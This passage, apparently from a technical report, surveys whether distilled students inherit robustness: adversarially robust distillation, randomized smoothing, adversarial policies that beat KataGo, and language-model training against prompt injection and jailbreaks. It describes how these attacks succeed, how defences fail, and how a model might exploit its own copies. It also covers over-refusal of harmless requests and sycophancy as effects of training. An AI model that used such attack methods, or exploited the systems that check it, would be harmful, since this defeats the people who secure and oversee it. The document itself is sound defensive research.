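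Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three stronger attacks, each of which succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation increased the average change an attack needed, measured as Euclidean distance, from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this a marginal benefit, and on digits they found no relation between the temperature and the change required. They also fooled the distilled network with images made using only an ordinary network. However, the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they divided the logits by the temperature, and they couldn't explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that the defence "can now be evaded" and proposed a variant.

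The measured fall from 95.89% to 0.45% reflected the weakness of one attack. A company that tests its email student only with attacks designed for the old assistant could also mistake weak attacks for a robust student.

### Students of robust teachers

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether a student inherits its teacher's robustness. They began with an ordinary teacher, and both it and its students had 0% robust accuracy. They then used teachers that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, including one trained with a variant called TRADES. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, in 20 gradient steps.

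The table shows robust accuracy for these teachers and for students that use MobileNetV2, a small network. In ordinary distillation, the student trained only on unaltered images. The last column is for adversarially robust distillation, which Goldblum and colleagues introduced. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes.

| Teacher and dataset | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, adversarially robust distillation |
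|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 44.46% | 38.21% | 50.22% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 45.75% | 5.46% | not reported |
| WideResNet with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.61% | 21.69% | 50.42% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.36% | 1.30% | 27.64% |

With the ResNet18 teacher, ordinary distillation produced a student that kept 86% of its teacher's robust accuracy, even though the student was never trained on attacked images. With the first WideResNet teacher, which was slightly more robust, the student kept only 12%. That student classified 92.49% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.41% for its teacher, so it had probably learned to use patterns that the teacher did not use. On at least 40% of the test images, the teacher was right under attack and the student was wrong. But ordinary networks fail on nearly every image under this attack, so the result doesn't show that distillation added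 weaknesses beyond those from ordinary training.

Developers often train a student partly on the teacher's answers and partly on the correct labels. Goldblum and colleagues found that giving the correct labels even a small weight removed much of the robustness the student inherited. With the ResNet18 teacher, a nominal weight of 1% on the correct labels reduced the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a weight of 5% reduced it to 9.65%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 76.86% to 91.58% over the same range. A company that corrects its assistant's records by hand before training on them might face a similar trade-off, because training on the corrections rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the right answer, including patterns the secure teacher couldn't use.

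Adversarially robust distillation attacks the student throughout training. For each image x, a program looks for a small change δ that makes the current student fail. Training then adjusts the student S so that its answer to the changed image moves closer to the answer that the teacher T gives for the original. In symbols, it minimises the average of

KL(S(x + δ), T(x)),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. On CIFAR-100, this almost closed the gap between student and teacher, although that run also gave the correct labels a small weight.

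In the TRADES results, the student was large enough to be much more robust than ordinary distillation made it. It has only 5% as many parameters as its teacher, but its robustness reached 50.42% with the new method, compared with 21.69% when it was distilled on unaltered images. The capacity theorems raise the possibility that a student is too small to be robust, but here ordinary training failed to find a robust solution that the network could represent.

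Most of the robustness in the last column seems to come from the attacks during training rather than from the teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues used their method with an ordinary ResNet18 teacher, which had no robustness, the student still reached 44.61% robust accuracy. With a robust ResNet18 teacher, the student reached 50.22%. The same kind of network reached 46.90% through adversarial training without any teacher.

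The target of the attacks also mattered. When Goldblum and colleagues added images that attacked the teacher to ordinary distillation, the student's robust accuracy rose only from 38.21% to 38.33%. So if the company pairs hostile emails with the secure assistant's harmless responses, the emails probably need to attack the student rather than the assistant, and the company has to keep finding new ones as the student changes. That search makes training much slower. With a WideResNet teacher, ordinary distillation took about 5 hours and adversarially robust distillation took 41.

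Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, also found that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. To fix this, they train the student to match the teacher's gradients as well as its answers, so that it learns how small changes to the image would change the teacher's answer. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the student can be at least as robust as the teacher. The method needs a teacher with a usable gradient, which an assistant that passes a date through ordinary code doesn't have.

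*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) finds that some of the most robust teachers produce students with poor robustness, even when the students are attacked during training. It compares a diverse set of teachers using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Sorting the results by the teacher's architecture revealed no consistent trend, so the common explanation that a small student can't keep up with a large teacher can't fully explain the finding.

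*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also examines why robust teachers can fail to produce robust students. Whatever the reason, even the most secure teacher may produce a vulnerable student, so the student needs to be attacked after training to test its robustness.

### Training normally on data from a robust model

A robust model can also pass on its robustness through the images used to train another model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that do predict the right label but that an attacker can reverse with tiny changes. Suppose y is +1 for dogs and −1 for other images, and a feature f assigns a number f(x) to each image x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker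 makes the worst permitted change to every image. The shape of an ear might be a robust feature, while a texture too faint for people to see might be useful but not robust.

To keep only the robust features, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. They trained a robust network with adversarial training.
2. For each training image, such as a dog, they took another image at random, perhaps a truck. They adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the dog.
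3. They labelled the adjusted image "dog" and trained a new network on the rebuilt set in the normal way, without any attacks.

The starting image is random, so whatever remains of the truck doesn't help predict the label. The table compares the new network with two others. The size of an attack is the Euclidean length of the change to the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks of size 0.25 | Attacks of size 0.5 |
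|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Normal, on the rebuilt images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The rebuilt data passed on a good deal of robustness, but much less than adversarial training provides. The type of network trained on the data made little difference, so the data wasn't just encoding the original model's parameters. When Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, robust accuracy stayed below 1%.

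Part of the loss came from training the new network on rebuilt photographs but testing it on ordinary ones. Against attacks of size 0.25, its robust accuracy was 62% on new images rebuilt in the same way but only 48% on ordinary ones. A student that learned from cleaned-up emails would face a similar change when it started to read real mail.

Another experiment shows why students pick up fragile patterns so readily. Ilyas and colleagues changed each image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the dataset looks wrongly labelled. A network trained on it still got 63.3% of ordinary test images right, when guessing would get 10%. The invisible patterns therefore carry real information about the class. Ordinary distillation doesn't penalize a student for using them, because they help it match the teacher's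 answers on unaltered images.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examines why networks trained on rebuilt data are less robust than adversarially trained ones. For some attack sizes, most successful attacks used the fragile patterns that the rebuilding was supposed to remove. This counts against another possible explanation, that rebuilt data fails to protect against attacks that exploit flaws in the network unrelated to any useful pattern. The paper concludes that the fragile patterns re-emerge because robust features themselves contain fragile but useful ones, and that normal training often can't make a network ignore them.

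### Voting over noisy copies

All the teachers so far are single networks that learned whatever robustness they have. Randomised smoothing is closer to a decomposed system because it builds a robust classifier from many calls to a classifier that may be easy to fool. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts with any base classifier f. To classify an image x, the method makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer.

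Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −2.33, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. For comparison, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by all 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

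The proof considers the worst base classifier that is consistent with these probabilities. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. In the two-class case, a classifier that answers A on 99% of the original cloud must still answer A on at least

Φ(2.33 − |δ|/σ)

of the shifted one. With σ = 0.5, that is 63% for a change of length 1, and it falls to 50% at a length of 1.16, where the vote could go either way. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about f.

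Voting helps little when all the copies receive the same attack, as the password example showed, but it works here because each copy receives a different noisy version of the image. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so it obscures the attack. This isn't meta-execution, because each copy still receives the whole image.

Certifying a smoothed classifier against larger changes lowers its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier was right and certified against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of test images, and its ordinary accuracy at that setting was 67%. For changes of up to 1.0, the figures were 37% and 57%. Each certificate also takes many calls to the classifier, because the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. If σ = 0.5 and every noisy copy gets the same label, 100 copies give 99.9% confidence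 that p_A is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75. With 1,000 copies, the radius grows to 1.23.

A company might therefore distil the smoothed classifier into a network that looks at the clean image once. The student could agree with the vote on every training image and still have no certificate, because the theorem relies on how the vote works and the student doesn't vote. A right answer for x doesn't guarantee a right answer for x + δ. Other methods can certify a network directly, but in 2019 the exact ones worked only for networks of moderate size.

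The student might still be robust in practice. The vote's probabilities change smoothly as the image changes, so a student could in principle learn a smooth rule, though proving that it had learned one is a separate problem.

Research on transferring certified robustness avoids this by smoothing the student as well. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) uses a base classifier trained for smoothing as the teacher. It adds Gaussian noise to the training images and trains the student to reduce the distance between its outputs and the teacher's on the same noisy images. The student learns to give stable answers under noise, which increases the radius that smoothing can certify. But the certificate applies to the smoothed student, so every certified answer still requires many calls to the student. The method shortens training, and when no suitable teacher exists,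 it first trains a smaller, faster-to-train network as the teacher.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that researchers have used adversarially trained teachers to improve students' empirical robustness, which is resistance to attacks that have been tried. The paper aims to extend adversarial distillation to certified robustness, which is backed by a proof.

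### From pixels to text

These experiments measure an attack by its size, as the Lipschitz constant does, which suits images better than emails. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel changes by 8 brightness levels, so researchers know the right answer for every permitted attack. In an email, changing just "Thursday" to "Friday" changes the right answer. A certified radius of 1.16 therefore does not measure resistance to prompt injection.

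Smoothing itself can be adapted to text. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the method beyond Gaussian noise and continuous data. For example, one could delete words at random. Suppose each copy of a spam filter receives a random 10% of an email's words, and 95% of copies classify the original email correctly. If an attacker inserts five words, a copy receives none of them with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and its input is then just a random sample of the original. At least 95% × 59%, or 56%, of copies will therefore still be right, which is enough to keep the majority vote correct.

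This guarantee covers at most six inserted words, so 50 would easily exceed it. It also requires the evidence to be spread throughout the email, as it may be for spam. If Dana mentions the date of the lunch only once, 90% of the copies won't have it. A student that reads the full email once would again lose the guarantee.

Adversarially robust distillation is easier to apply to text. A program could search for a passage that makes the email student misbehave, insert it into an ordinary email, and train the student to give the same answer the assistant gave to the original email. Some developers train language models against prompt injection in a similar way. But gradients guide the search less reliably than they do for images, because words don't vary continuously as pixels do. A search limited to one style of attack also leaves the student untested against others.

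These percentages don't apply to the email assistant, because its code enforces its limits on every email, while even the best teacher in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments failed on 43% of images under attack. The email student's task is also simpler, since it only has to learn that nothing except the proposed date matters. That could make the rule easier to learn than robust vision, but none of the image experiments tests this. They do show that a student can match a secure teacher on ordinary inputs without being secure. The first WideResNet student was more accurate than its teacher on ordinary photographs but lost almost nine-tenths of the teacher's robustness.

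## Go programs trained by repeated search and imitation

Programs that play the board game Go are trained by repeating amplification and distillation many times, whereas the image experiments distil a teacher once. Researchers have attacked these programs with and without the amplification step. Comparing the results gives a rough measure of how much protection amplification adds and how much of it the distilled network keeps.

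In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### Tree search as amplification

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, contains a neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The program doesn't play directly from these outputs. It first runs a tree search of 1,600 steps, each of which follows one line of play into the future. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule that such searches use. On the program's own turns, the line continues with the move c that has the highest value of

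V(c) + α × p(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the program's estimated chances, averaged over the positions already examined after c, and p(c) is the probability the network gives to c. The search has examined n(c) positions from c onwards and N from the position before it, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position and the search updates the averages.

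After the search, the program favours the moves it examined most. If the network gave a move a probability of 20%, but the search used 800 of its 1,600 steps on it, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards 50%. The next search starts from the improved network.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in October 2017, Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for his plan. The network is A, the tree search is the amplification, and distillation means training the network to "bypass this expensive search process". *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the same loop under the name expert iteration, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models.

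Christiano and colleagues point out that iterated amplification, unlike expert iteration, has no external reward to learn from. Every game of Go has a winner, so training always has a correct result to learn from, however badly both sides played. This makes Go a favourable case for repeated search and imitation. Christiano agreed with a commenter that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

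### Two attacks on KataGo

KataGo, which trains in the same way, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They measured its search in visits, the number of tree search steps per move. They estimated that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo is superhuman with more than 128 visits.

Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. They trained a much smaller Go program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the smaller program's moves as training data. That program also searched, with 600 visits, but it took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network instead of its own. It began by playing randomly, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved on to stronger versions and, in the second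 attack, to versions with more search.

The first attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. The attacking program secures one corner and leaves stray stones across the rest of the board. KataGo's network estimates that it is far ahead and passes, the attacking program passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained on and configured to use, areas that still contain those stray stones don't count for KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. Training the attack took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

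Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids passing too early. The first attack lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a second one, which exploits a different weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones that form a ring. The attacking program places a small group that appears lost and lets KataGo surround it, then gradually surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won all 1,000 games when the original KataGo played without search.

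Neither attacking program is good at Go. A novice on the research team beat both, and the cyclic one ranked at about beginner level on a public server. Its strategy still works against other programs. Without further training, the cyclic program won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best humans almost never beat. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous handicap. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on a public program and use it on a private one.

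### How much protection the search added

The passing attack almost always beat KataGo's network without search, but enough search stopped it. When the attacking program simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits and 8% with 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32 or more. The network had learned to imitate searches of up to 1,500 visits, so this is the closest the Go experiments come to showing a student that lacks its teacher's robustness.

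Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudges these games because they look nothing like the games it played against itself in training. If so, search could have found the right answer, but it was never run on such positions during training. The email student has the same problem with hostile emails that are missing from its records. However, the passing attack was trained only against KataGo without search. An attack trained against KataGo with search might have worked both with and without it.

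The cyclic attack was trained against search, which gave much less protection against it. The attack's win rate fell from 100% without search to 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them may be chance. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Search also loses to this attack, so the network had little robustness to inherit, and the results can't show whether distillation reduces robustness.

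Christiano wanted amplification to multiply the attacker's work, and the compute used in training gives a rough measure of whether it did. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cyclic attack's training run first produced a program that could beat KataGo's network alone after 164 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues' program reached a 65% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move after 750 GPU-days. The attacker's training compute therefore rose less than fivefold when the defender went from one visit per move to 4,096, and part of that increase came from running KataGo's search in the practice games.

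To see what the search was missing, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo found a correct move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. But attacks trained against more search required KataGo to see the danger further ahead. When it played with ten million visits, its last chance to win came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves when it played with 1,600. If each turn offers five plausible moves, looking two moves further ahead means examining 25 times as many sequences. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

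The same network evaluates the final position of every line in the search, unless the line reaches the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero doesn't play simulated games to the end, as the LessWrong user fig points out in *fig s shortform*, although Christiano's post implies that it does. If the search doesn't reach the capture, the network probably misjudges most of the positions examined in the same way, and averaging its estimates doesn't remove an error they share.

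The fall in the win rate may also overstate the protection. In most of these games, the attacking program predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions got worse as the search grew. KataGo may also create fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better. The ten positions avoid both problems, and they show that KataGo's judgement does improve with more search.

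None of this tests Christiano's security argument directly, because every step of the tree search gives the network the whole board. The equivalent for the email assistant would be thousands of model calls that each read the entire hostile email. Meta-execution depends on narrow views and on copies that avoid passing on harmful messages, and tree search has neither. KataGo's losses are evidence that extra computation and superhuman skill don't make a system secure by themselves. They don't show whether narrow views would have helped, and a step with a narrow view might also miss a ring that stretches across the board.

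### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The search had to find good moves in those positions, and the network learned to imitate them. By May 2023, the original attack won 5.8% of its games against the network alone and none of 50 against the network with 32 visits of search. So distillation passed on protection once the training data included the attack. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

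Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows the share of games that newly trained attacks won. It also shows the computation used to train each attack, including any earlier attacking program it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the defender.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's cost |
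|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
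| | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Different network design | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first defence left KataGo vulnerable to larger rings and to a new kind of attack. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, which a human player would not do. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from capturing one stone in return.

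The second defence alternated between training an attacking program and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, but with extremely few visits it stayed vulnerable even to attacks it had trained against. This again suggests that the network alone is less robust than the network with search.

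Christiano's plan for securing a student also retrains it until a search finds no more failures. With KataGo, the search was still finding successful attacks after nine rounds. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The hardened KataGo had also become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original version at 4,096 visits.

One of the separately trained attackers, which had never played the versions from earlier rounds, won 81% of games when the defended network used 512 visits of search but only 4% when it used 4,096. The cyclic attack on the original KataGo, by contrast, had quickly come to work against larger searches. Search therefore adds more protection when the network has already learned to resist related attacks, although the attacker from the final round still overcame this protection.

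For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that it might therefore learn a local rule for judging whether a group will survive, and that the rule might fail for larger groups. In a vision transformer, distant points can influence one another directly. The new program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but it too lost to the cyclic attack. Adapting the existing attack took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the defender. The attacker's share looks high because this defender had received little training.

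Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes either from this style of training or from deep learning more generally. Playing only against itself does little to make a program explore strategies that a copy of itself would never use. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) notes that a program can play strongly without having converged to perfect play, and cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that such programs may become champions without becoming true experts.

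Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defender while the attacker is still learning. A company could update an email student in this way if it runs the student on its own servers, but it could not update a copy that an attacker has downloaded.

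### FAR AI's risk rating

Several of the researchers behind both KataGo papers work at FAR AI, a non-profit research institute. In March 2023, the institute published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which rates how likely various alignment methods are to fail because one AI system exploits another. The paper uses "main system" for the system that training is meant to produce and "helper" for a system that helps train or check it. In iterated amplification with imitation, the helper is the starting model and the main system is the final model.

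| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Main system's incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Debate and similar forms of assisted oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Plain imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification with imitation | High | Low | Medium |

The model has little incentive to fool the teacher because imitation rewards matching the teacher's answers, and fooling the teacher doesn't improve the match. It also has an incentive to avoid asking its own copies questions that would make them fail. Its ability to make them fail is high, though, because a model that consults copies of itself may have information about their weaknesses. If one question in the tree is harmful, its answer could "infect" the rest, a danger the institute links to security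 amplification.

FAR AI calls the table subjective and reports no experiment on iterated amplification. The researchers who made the ratings know the KataGo results well, so the ratings aren't independent support for those results. The ratings also concern exploitation by the main system. Even if imitation gives the student little incentive to exploit its teacher, an outsider who sends a hostile email has a strong incentive to exploit the student. FAR AI worries less about a main system that outsiders can fool than about a vulnerable helper, because a flaw in the helper can affect what the main system learns. But in iterated amplification, the main system from one round becomes the helper in the next.

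## Language models trained to imitate a protected or deliberating system

In Go, the teacher loses to the cyclic attack almost as often as its student, so the student can gain little protection by imitating it. In several experiments with language models, the teacher has a clearer advantage. The teacher may read the input without the attack, answer from a cleaned-up copy, debate the question with other agents, or be given a written policy. The student has to reach the same answers without that help.

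### A teacher that never sees the attack

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of one language model. The teacher copy never changes and reads only clean text. The student copy often reads the same text with a prompt injection hidden in it, and training pushes its answers towards the teacher's. For example, the teacher reads Dana's email proposing lunch on Friday and books the lunch. The student reads the same email with an injected passage about bank statements and learns to book the lunch as if the passage weren't there.

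The model produces its own training data in four steps.

1. It invents a small simulated environment with three to six tools, a user request, and a program that checks whether the request has been fulfilled.
2. It tries to fulfil the request. The researchers keep only the runs that pass the check, until they have 10,000.
3. In a separate call, the model plays the attacker. It sees the output of one tool and an attacker's goal, but not the user's request, and writes an instruction to hide in that output.
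4. The student reads each run either with or without the hidden instructions, with equal probability. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of KL(q, p), where q is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token after the clean text, and p is the student's after the text it has read.

Adversarially robust distillation does much the same for image classifiers, but it searches for new attacks on the student throughout training, whereas RAISED uses only attacks written in advance.

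The table shows results for three open models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer test in which outside content may also contain instructions the agent should follow.

| Model and test | Attack success before | Attack success after | Tasks completed under attack, before | Tasks completed under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% | 1.0% | 64.0% | 80.5% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% | 1.6% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
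| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% | 0.5% | 39.9% | 46.4% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% | 1.9% | 19.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, AgentDojo | 5.8% | 0.9% | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen, AgentDyn | 4.2% | 0.1% | 64.8% | 65.1% |

A model that reads everything in one prompt can learn to ignore most injections of a familiar kind. However, these attacks were all static, and even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying.

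A model could also lower the rate at which attacks succeed by refusing to act on anything it reads, but this would make it useless for many jobs. In one example, a user asks for a password change and the system emails a verification code. The original model finds the code in the inbox and finishes the job, while a model with earlier defensive training stops and asks the user for the code. RAISED mostly avoids this problem. Without any attack, Gemma completed 61.7% of AgentDyn tasks before RAISED training and 60.0% after. SecAlign++, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer the right response over one that follows an injected instruction, reduced this to 45.6%.

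The choice of training target explains part of the difference. Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma on one outside dataset in several ways. It completed 17.5% of AgentDyn tasks when trained to imitate the dataset's fixed answers, and 55.5% when trained to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Attacks succeeded about 2% of the time in both cases. This could be a problem for a company that distils a decomposed system, because ordinary code produces the final command as a single answer without probabilities. However, some of the loss may be due to the answers coming from an outside source, and a student that only books lunches needs fewer of the abilities that could be lost.

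The hidden instructions still affect the student. Dhouib and colleagues compared the model's internal state on 88 pairs of clean and attacked AgentDojo texts. At the layer where the injection had its largest effect, training roughly halved that effect, from 0.45 to 0.23 on a relative scale. On 72 of the pairs, the original model began the tool call that the attacker wanted in 62.5% of cases, and the student did so in 12.5%. A model can begin the call without achieving the attacker's goal, which may explain why this figure is so much higher than the attack success rate. In the email assistant, the corresponding effect on the planning model is zero, because that model never reads the email.

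Spotlighting, a defence that needs no training, puts markers around everything a tool returns and adds a prompt instruction not to follow any commands between them. It reduced the AgentDojo success rate to 0.9% on Qwen, the same as RAISED, but raised it from 39.5% to 43.9% on Gemma. A strong model may therefore pass a static test with a few extra sentences in its prompt, which would make the test a poor measure of what training has added.

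Unlike Christiano's teacher, the RAISED teacher has no defense of its own against attacks. It answers correctly because the researchers inserted the attack themselves and can give it the text without the attack. A hostile email from outside may have no clean version. Christiano's secured email assistant can process such an email as it stands, so a company could collect real attacks and pair each with the assistant's harmless answer, creating training examples that RAISED cannot produce.

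### The same idea applied to jailbreaks

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train models to resist jailbreaks. They take harmful requests that a model refuses when they are stated plainly but answers when they are wrapped in a role-play or buried in a list of innocent questions. They then train the model to respond to the wrapped request with the refusal it gave to the plain one, an approach they call consistency training. The training used between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

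They also tried a version that works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It trains the model so that its activations on the ending of the wrapped prompt match those on the same ending in the plain prompt. A third version used refusals written by an older model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off. The first two columns of figures show how often two sets of jailbreaks succeeded, and the last two show how often the model answered harmless requests that look dangerous.

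| Training | ClearHarm jailbreaks | WildguardTest jailbreaks | XSTest, harmless | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| On the model's own refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| On its own activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| On an older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training on refusals stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. These requests are not typical of what users ask, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix much of the problem. The test mixed jailbreak types that the model had seen in training with types that it hadn't, so the combined figures don't show how well the training works against a new type. The experiments also didn't include an attacker who adapts to the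 trained model.

The teacher can be a different model from the student. Training the small model Gemma 3 4B on refusals from a previous-generation model cut successful attacks on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, while training it on its own refusals cut them only to 33.7%. This is encouraging for training on the output of a decomposed system, which may phrase its answers quite differently from the student.

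But a weaker teacher can also pass on its weaknesses. In a related experiment, Irpan and colleagues trained models to avoid sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more sycophantic when they trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, and its accuracy on ordinary exam questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Wei Dai objected to meta-execution on the grounds that splitting a task destroys some of the system's knowledge. If he is right, a student trained on such a system's answers could lose knowledge it had before training.

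### How much of a clean view the student recovers

Irpan and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly compares a protected teacher with its student. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Without protection, the model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time.

For each question, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a version without the suggestion. They then gave it the version with the suggestion, but overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every layer and prompt position. The model processed the question almost as if it had never seen the suggestion, and it avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time. Some of the remaining 14% were ordinary mistakes, but in other cases the suggestion may still have had an effect, because the overwriting stopped when the model began its answer.

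Nobody can do this in ordinary use, because it requires a clean copy of each question. Consistency training tries to make the model behave the same way without that copy. After training on activations, the model avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time, recovering about two-fifths of the improvement that the clean copy gave. After training on answers, it did so 62% of the time, recovering about a third.

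Every student fell well short of the protected model it was trained to match, partly because of the choice of method. Direct preference optimization, which trains the model towards the good answer and away from the bad one, reached 72%, or about three-fifths of the improvement. Training on activations was also at a disadvantage because it covered only the shared text at the end of the two prompt versions, whereas the overwriting covered the whole prompt. The experiment used a very small model and a fixed kind of suggestion, and nobody searched for the most effective wording.

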